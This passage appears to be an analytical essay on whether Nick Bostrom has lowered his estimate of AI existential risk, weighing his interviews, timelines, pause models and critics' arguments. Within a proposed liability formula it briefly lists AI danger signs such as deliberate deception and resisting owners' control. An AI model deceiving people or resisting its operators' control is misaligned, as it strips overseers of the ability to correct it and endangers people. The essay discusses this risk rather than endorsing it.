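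The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the model rewards company leaders and early investors for increasing existential risk. Dai had declined to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, and by the time of the discussion it was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. Bostrom answered that these people had followed the existing rules, and that moral blame might be a better response than confiscating their gains afterwards. He was open to higher taxes, such as an extra 10% on incomes above a trillion dollars, but not to rates close to 100%.

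That answer deals with fairness to investors better than with Dai's point about incentives, because a tax on all very large profits falls equally on careful and reckless companies. Another commenter suggested using a liability rule proposed by the economist Robin Hanson. A company whose AI did harm would owe

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm, M is a fixed extra amount, F is a number greater than 1, and N counts how many of eight danger signs contributed. These include deliberate deception, improving itself and resisting its owners' control. If H and M were each $10 million and F were 2, a company would owe $20 million with no danger signs and $640 million with five. The rule would punish dangerous designs after small accidents, without anyone having to pause. It fits Bostrom's model, since the host government makes the law, but it can't do much about a first accident that kills everyone.

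### The case for stopping earlier

Supporters of a moratorium can argue that Bostrom relies on a pause that nobody will be able to make. If several companies reach AGI within weeks of each other, none can stop for long without falling behind. Bostrom partly concedes this. He writes in the 2026 paper that strong competition leaves the leader less room to pause, and he told Rogan he doubted that voluntary slowdowns would happen.

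Later that summer, OpenAI voluntarily paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and test Astra further, according to Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. So voluntary pauses are possible, but even at the fastest rate of progress Bostrom considers, three weeks of research would remove only about 7% of the risk.

Rodriguez thinks that companies can't go much further alone, because a company that waits can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Each would therefore prefer another to go first, even if all of them want to slow down. She adds that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. A moratorium that applied to every company would remove this disadvantage of being careful.

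She also points out that governments could stop companies from building more powerful models while everyone kept using existing ones, which could still transform science and medicine. This makes a recession less likely than Bostrom's list suggests. His main complaint about delay remains, because he expects superintelligence to cure ageing, and people would keep dying while they waited for the cure.

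One reader of the 2025 paper told Bostrom that the only safe AGI is no AGI, and that people know how to stop developing AI but don't know how to align it. Any single company does know how to stop, since it can turn off its computers. It is much less clear that anyone knows how to make every company and government stop, and most of Bostrom's fourteen dangers come from trying to make them do so.

Moratorium supporters have a stronger point about preparation. If the United States and China halted together, neither would need a lead over the other to pause safely, and Bostrom is open to such a halt. But the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as a large training run, where inspectors could go and what would happen if one side cheated. If they left this until AGI was about to arrive, the negotiations could take up the months they had hoped to use for safety research.

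## Has his estimate of the danger fallen?

Bostrom's preference for short pauses over long ones might mean that he now thinks AI is less dangerous, but his public statements could have other explanations. He might think a permanent ban is more likely than he used to, or that another warning from him adds little now that so many people give them. He might also give more weight than before to people alive today, who lose most from a delay.

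Each of these changes would also lead him to say some things that the others would not.

| What might have changed | What he would probably say | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| He thinks disaster is less likely | Alignment is turning out to be easier than he feared | Saying that his old fears look justified |
| He thinks a permanent ban is more likely | Opinion or politics has moved towards a ban | Saying that nobody could stop AI anyway |
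| He thinks his warnings add less | Plenty of other people now work on the problem | Arguing with the people who still give warnings |
| He gives more weight to people alive today | Even a pause that ends does great harm, because people die while they wait | Saying that safety should always come before speed |

Several of these could be true at once.

### How his emphasis could change without his estimate

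Suppose Bostrom thinks that AI has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if people build it, and that there is a 0.1% chance of a permanent ban. Suppose he also thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, and divides his interview time between them in proportion to how likely they are. In 100 hours of interviews, he would spend about half an hour on the ban. If the chance of a ban then rose to 2%, he would spend about nine hours on it.

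He would still think AI about ten times as likely as a ban to ruin the future, and he would still spend 91 of the 100 hours saying so. The later recordings would contain about eighteen times as much talk of a ban, which listeners might mistake for a sign that he had stopped worrying about AI. His estimate of the total danger would have risen from 20.1% to 21.6%, because a permanent ban would replace a 20% chance of catastrophe with a certain one.

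The number of other people giving warnings could have a similar effect. Bostrom told Read that for decades perhaps five people had been thinking about how to control advanced AI. One more person's warning matters much less when thousands of others are giving it, so he could stop repeating a warning he still believes.

Changing whose lives he counts could change his recommendation even more. Suppose two people both put the risk at 20% and expect research to remove a tenth of it each year. In the timing models described earlier, the one who cares only about people alive today would launch after eight months, while the one who cares only about humanity's survival would wait 29 years.

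### What he has said about the odds

Bostrom has rarely put a number on the danger from AI. His 2002 paper gave a minimum of 25%, but that figure covered existential disasters of every kind. A LessWrong commenter recalled Bostrom putting the risk of doom at less than 50% in a lecture on *Superintelligence* soon after the book came out. Another commenter thought his 2014 estimate was below 20%.

Both figures are secondhand and give only upper limits, so they don't show whether his estimate has fallen. If Bostrom meant 45% by "less than 50%" and now thinks 15%, his estimate has fallen by two-thirds, but if he meant 10%, it has risen.

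He does not appear to have given a number for AI since 2023, but he has given some idea of which way his estimate has moved. A commenter who had listened to his conversation with the podcaster Liv Boeree, from around the time *Deep Utopia* came out, reported that it had gone up, at least if one included dangers other than AI. The commenter who remembered the lecture guessed that it had fallen because the public was now more aware of the danger, which was sensible, since a warning is less likely to come true if people act on it.

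This was a listener's paraphrase, and the listener advised others to hear the interview for themselves. Even if the paraphrase is accurate, Bostrom's total could have risen because he had become more worried about other inventions, while his estimate for AI alone stayed the same or fell.

In an interview that the news site Coda Story published in autumn 2025, Bostrom said many people expect life to go on more or less as it is, with "a little war here, a cool new gadget there", which he found implausible. He compared the human condition to a ball rolling along a thin beam. The ball will probably fall off, but "it's hard to predict in which direction". On one side is extinction or something comparably bad, and on the other is a kind of utopia.

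The image suggests that Bostrom still took the possibility of disaster very seriously, since someone who put the chance at 2% would not find the direction hard to predict. We can't infer from it that he would say 50%, because people can also find it hard to predict an outcome with odds of 70 to 30.

The same interview has some of the best evidence that he had become more hopeful. He said people had been "quite lucky so far", because many of the early staff at the leading AI companies had thought seriously about alignment for years. He also said that the effects of AI had been mostly positive, and that he expected the benefits to keep far outweighing the harms until the final stage. After that, it was "more of an open question" whether the result would be utopia or catastrophe.

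He also told Coda Story that competition could make the final stage go badly. If alignment turns out to be hard, a careful developer might need a year or two to train and test a system. It might not get that time with ten or twenty groups racing, because someone would always be willing to cut more corners. Asked how far he trusted the people in Silicon Valley, he said that in a sense he didn't really trust anybody, because humans are "not fully competent here".

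The strongest evidence against a large fall in Bostrom's estimate is an interview that apparently took place in mid-2026. In *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Max Raskin asked him whether he felt lucky that the subjects he had spent his career on were now so fashionable. Bostrom answered that much of his work was about how things could go wrong, and that it was sad this still looked plausible. He said the world would be safer if he had been "barking up the wrong tree", but that there really did seem to be big difficulties with alignment, which he called "an unfortunate vindication".

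Someone who had decided alignment was easy would not say that. Bostrom also raised the danger himself, in answer to a friendly question about his success, so he was not just agreeing with a worried interviewer.

When he talked to Joe Rogan that July, he discussed a danger that doesn't require a misaligned system. According to Shortform, he thought AI systems that are very good at persuasion might help people make better decisions, but might also split civilisation into hostile factions or drive it into a kind of collective insanity. He had told the Swiss site Watson that the risk from AI remained considerable.

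### How soon he thinks it could come

Bostrom's timelines have become much shorter. In 2014 he thought superintelligence was somewhat likely to arrive this century. By November 2023 he saw no clear barrier to AI systems beyond human control arriving within a year or two. The listener who summarised the Boeree interview reported that Bostrom had moved towards earlier dates because progress had been a bit faster than he expected. In 2025 he said that a timeline of a year or two could not be ruled out. According to Shortform, he and Rogan agreed in July 2026 that nobody could still be confident that superintelligence was decades away, and that it might take only a few years.

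In these remarks, he says only that he can't rule out a short wait. He could still think a longer one was more likely. Someone who sees a 5% chance of superintelligence within two years can't rule it out. Superintelligence didn't arrive within two years of his interview with Read, but that doesn't show he was wrong.

By Bostrom's reasoning in *Superintelligence*, advanced AI should be more dangerous if it arrives sooner, because researchers will have had less time to learn how to control it. If they remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a system that arrives ten years sooner carries almost three times the risk. So for Bostrom's estimate of the danger to fall, some good news would have to offset his shorter timelines.

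Bostrom does have some reasons to lower his estimate. Far more people work on alignment than in 2014. The listener also reported that Bostrom now found a slow or medium-speed takeoff more credible, relative to a fast one, than he had before. A slower takeoff would give people more time to notice and correct a mistake. A few months earlier, he had told Read that he still expected a faster takeoff than most people did, but that could be true even if he had moved some way towards a slower one. He has not explained how these changes together affect his estimate.

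### A "fretful optimist"

Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan* had called Bostrom a "fretful optimist" by November 2025, months before he used the phrase with Levy. He had said that, if things went well, people would look back on 2025 and "shudder in horror at the lives we lived".

That prediction depends on things going well, and so does most of his optimism. He told Levy that his excitement was consistent with "the real possibility of things going wrong". Someone who thinks AI has a 40% chance of killing everyone can still be excited about what happens if it doesn't.

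People who call themselves optimists usually expect things to turn out well, though, so the phrase is some evidence that Bostrom thinks a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. But if the LessWrong commenter remembered the lecture correctly, Bostrom already thought this shortly after *Superintelligence* came out, and the phrase would describe a view he has held all along.

Another remark to Levy is less reassuring than it sounds. Bostrom said it was "even more probable" that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence than if somebody does. This doesn't imply that he thinks the catastrophe Yudkowsky and Soares warn of is unlikely. Unless somebody finds a way to stop ageing, everyone now alive is practically certain to die, so even someone who put P(doom) at 90% could say the same thing.

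### Why accepting a high risk is not evidence of a low one

Bostrom's paper on timing caused much of the talk that he has changed his mind, but it is almost no evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is. He calculates how much risk would be worth accepting under different assumptions about how much risk there actually is.

Suppose a doctor works out that a patient should accept an operation even if it has a 60% chance of killing her. The doctor has told us how ill the patient is and how much she could gain, but not the operation's actual death rate, which could be 2% or 50%.

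The average starting risk in the paper's model of safety testing is 50%, but Bostrom chose the starting risks for illustration and never offered their average as his own forecast.

The fact that he wrote the paper is also only weak evidence that he thinks the risk is high. With a starting risk of 1%, launching at once would be best under nearly all of his assumptions, and there would be little point in calculating how long to wait. But he was answering people who think that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and a good way to answer them is to accept their number for the sake of argument and show that their conclusion still doesn't follow. He told Levy that developing AI would seem to raise the life expectancy of people alive today "even if it is quite risky", which leaves open whether he thinks it is.

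Even Häggström, one of the paper's harshest critics, did not take it as a sign that Bostrom had come to think AI safer.

### Does he now give more weight to people alive today?

A lower estimate of the danger would be the simplest explanation of the paper, and there may have been earlier signs of it. Häggström writes that Bostrom hinted at favouring speed in an October 2025 interview with the Swedish memory champion Jonas von Essen. He suggests that *Deep Utopia* might also have been a hint, though the book leaves open how long people should wait for AI.

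But in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He wrote this after readers had attacked the paper, when he had an obvious reason to distance himself from it, so a sceptic could give the statement little weight.

It fits the way he has worked before, though. In the same discussion he pointed out that his best-known papers on existential risk, including *Astronomical Waste*, mostly worked out what follows from the impersonal view, which he thought was even further from how governments make decisions. He asked his critic whether those papers deserved the same condemnation. He said that working out the consequences of different moral theories was valuable and a standard thing for philosophers to do.

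If we accept that defence, we have to apply it to the earlier papers too. We can't infer from the 2026 paper how much Bostrom cares about people alive today, or from *Astronomical Waste* how much he cared about future generations in 2003, so we can't measure a change in his values by comparing the two. His critic replied that the cases were different, because Bostrom had argued for his moral assumptions in the earlier work and hardly did so in 2026. The lack of argument may be a fault in the 2026 paper, but it also makes the paper weaker evidence that he holds its moral assumptions himself.

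His choice of subject still needs some explanation, since he wrote up the case for people alive today first and said the other half might never get done. He may have thought the person-affecting view deserved more attention than he had given it. He may also have thought the question was urgent. He told Raskin that anyone who wants to contribute may have only "a brief window of opportunity" between when an issue emerges and when it is settled. If superintelligence might be a few years away, a paper on when to launch it needs to be published soon, whatever its author thinks about future generations.

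### How well the other explanations fit

Bostrom told Read in 2023 that a ban seemed less unlikely than it had a year earlier, which directly supports the idea that he thinks a ban more likely. This explains his remarks in that interview well, but it explains what he said in 2026 less well. By then campaigners and politicians were openly calling for a ban, so we would expect him to talk about it more if it were his main worry. He included a permanent ban among the dangers of a pause in his paper on timing, but he did not mention it to Levy or Raskin, although Levy asked him directly what had changed.

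He has also said that his warnings add less than they used to. He told Read this, and according to the listener's summary of the Boeree interview, he said that pointing out what could go wrong had once seemed more pressing, and that if people avoided those dangers, they would have plenty of time afterwards to decide what to do with the future. This explains well why he wrote *Deep Utopia* when he did and why he told Boeree that he had always written about both sides. It does not explain why he then argued against Yudkowsky and Soares, since someone who only thinks a warning has become redundant can leave it to others.

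The idea that he now thinks AI is much safer has the least support. An estimate of only a few percent would be very hard to reconcile with what he told Raskin, Watson and Coda Story. He also still wants developers to slow down just before superintelligence, which would be odd to emphasise if he thought there was little danger left to remove. But someone who cared mainly about future generations might want that slowdown even if the risk were 1%.

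A smaller fall, such as from 40% to 25%, is much harder to rule out. At either figure, he could call the risk considerable and find the outcome just as hard to predict. His estimate could also have risen from 25% to 40%, and he could still have said almost everything he has said since 2023. To tell these possibilities apart, we would need to know his estimates from both 2014 and now.
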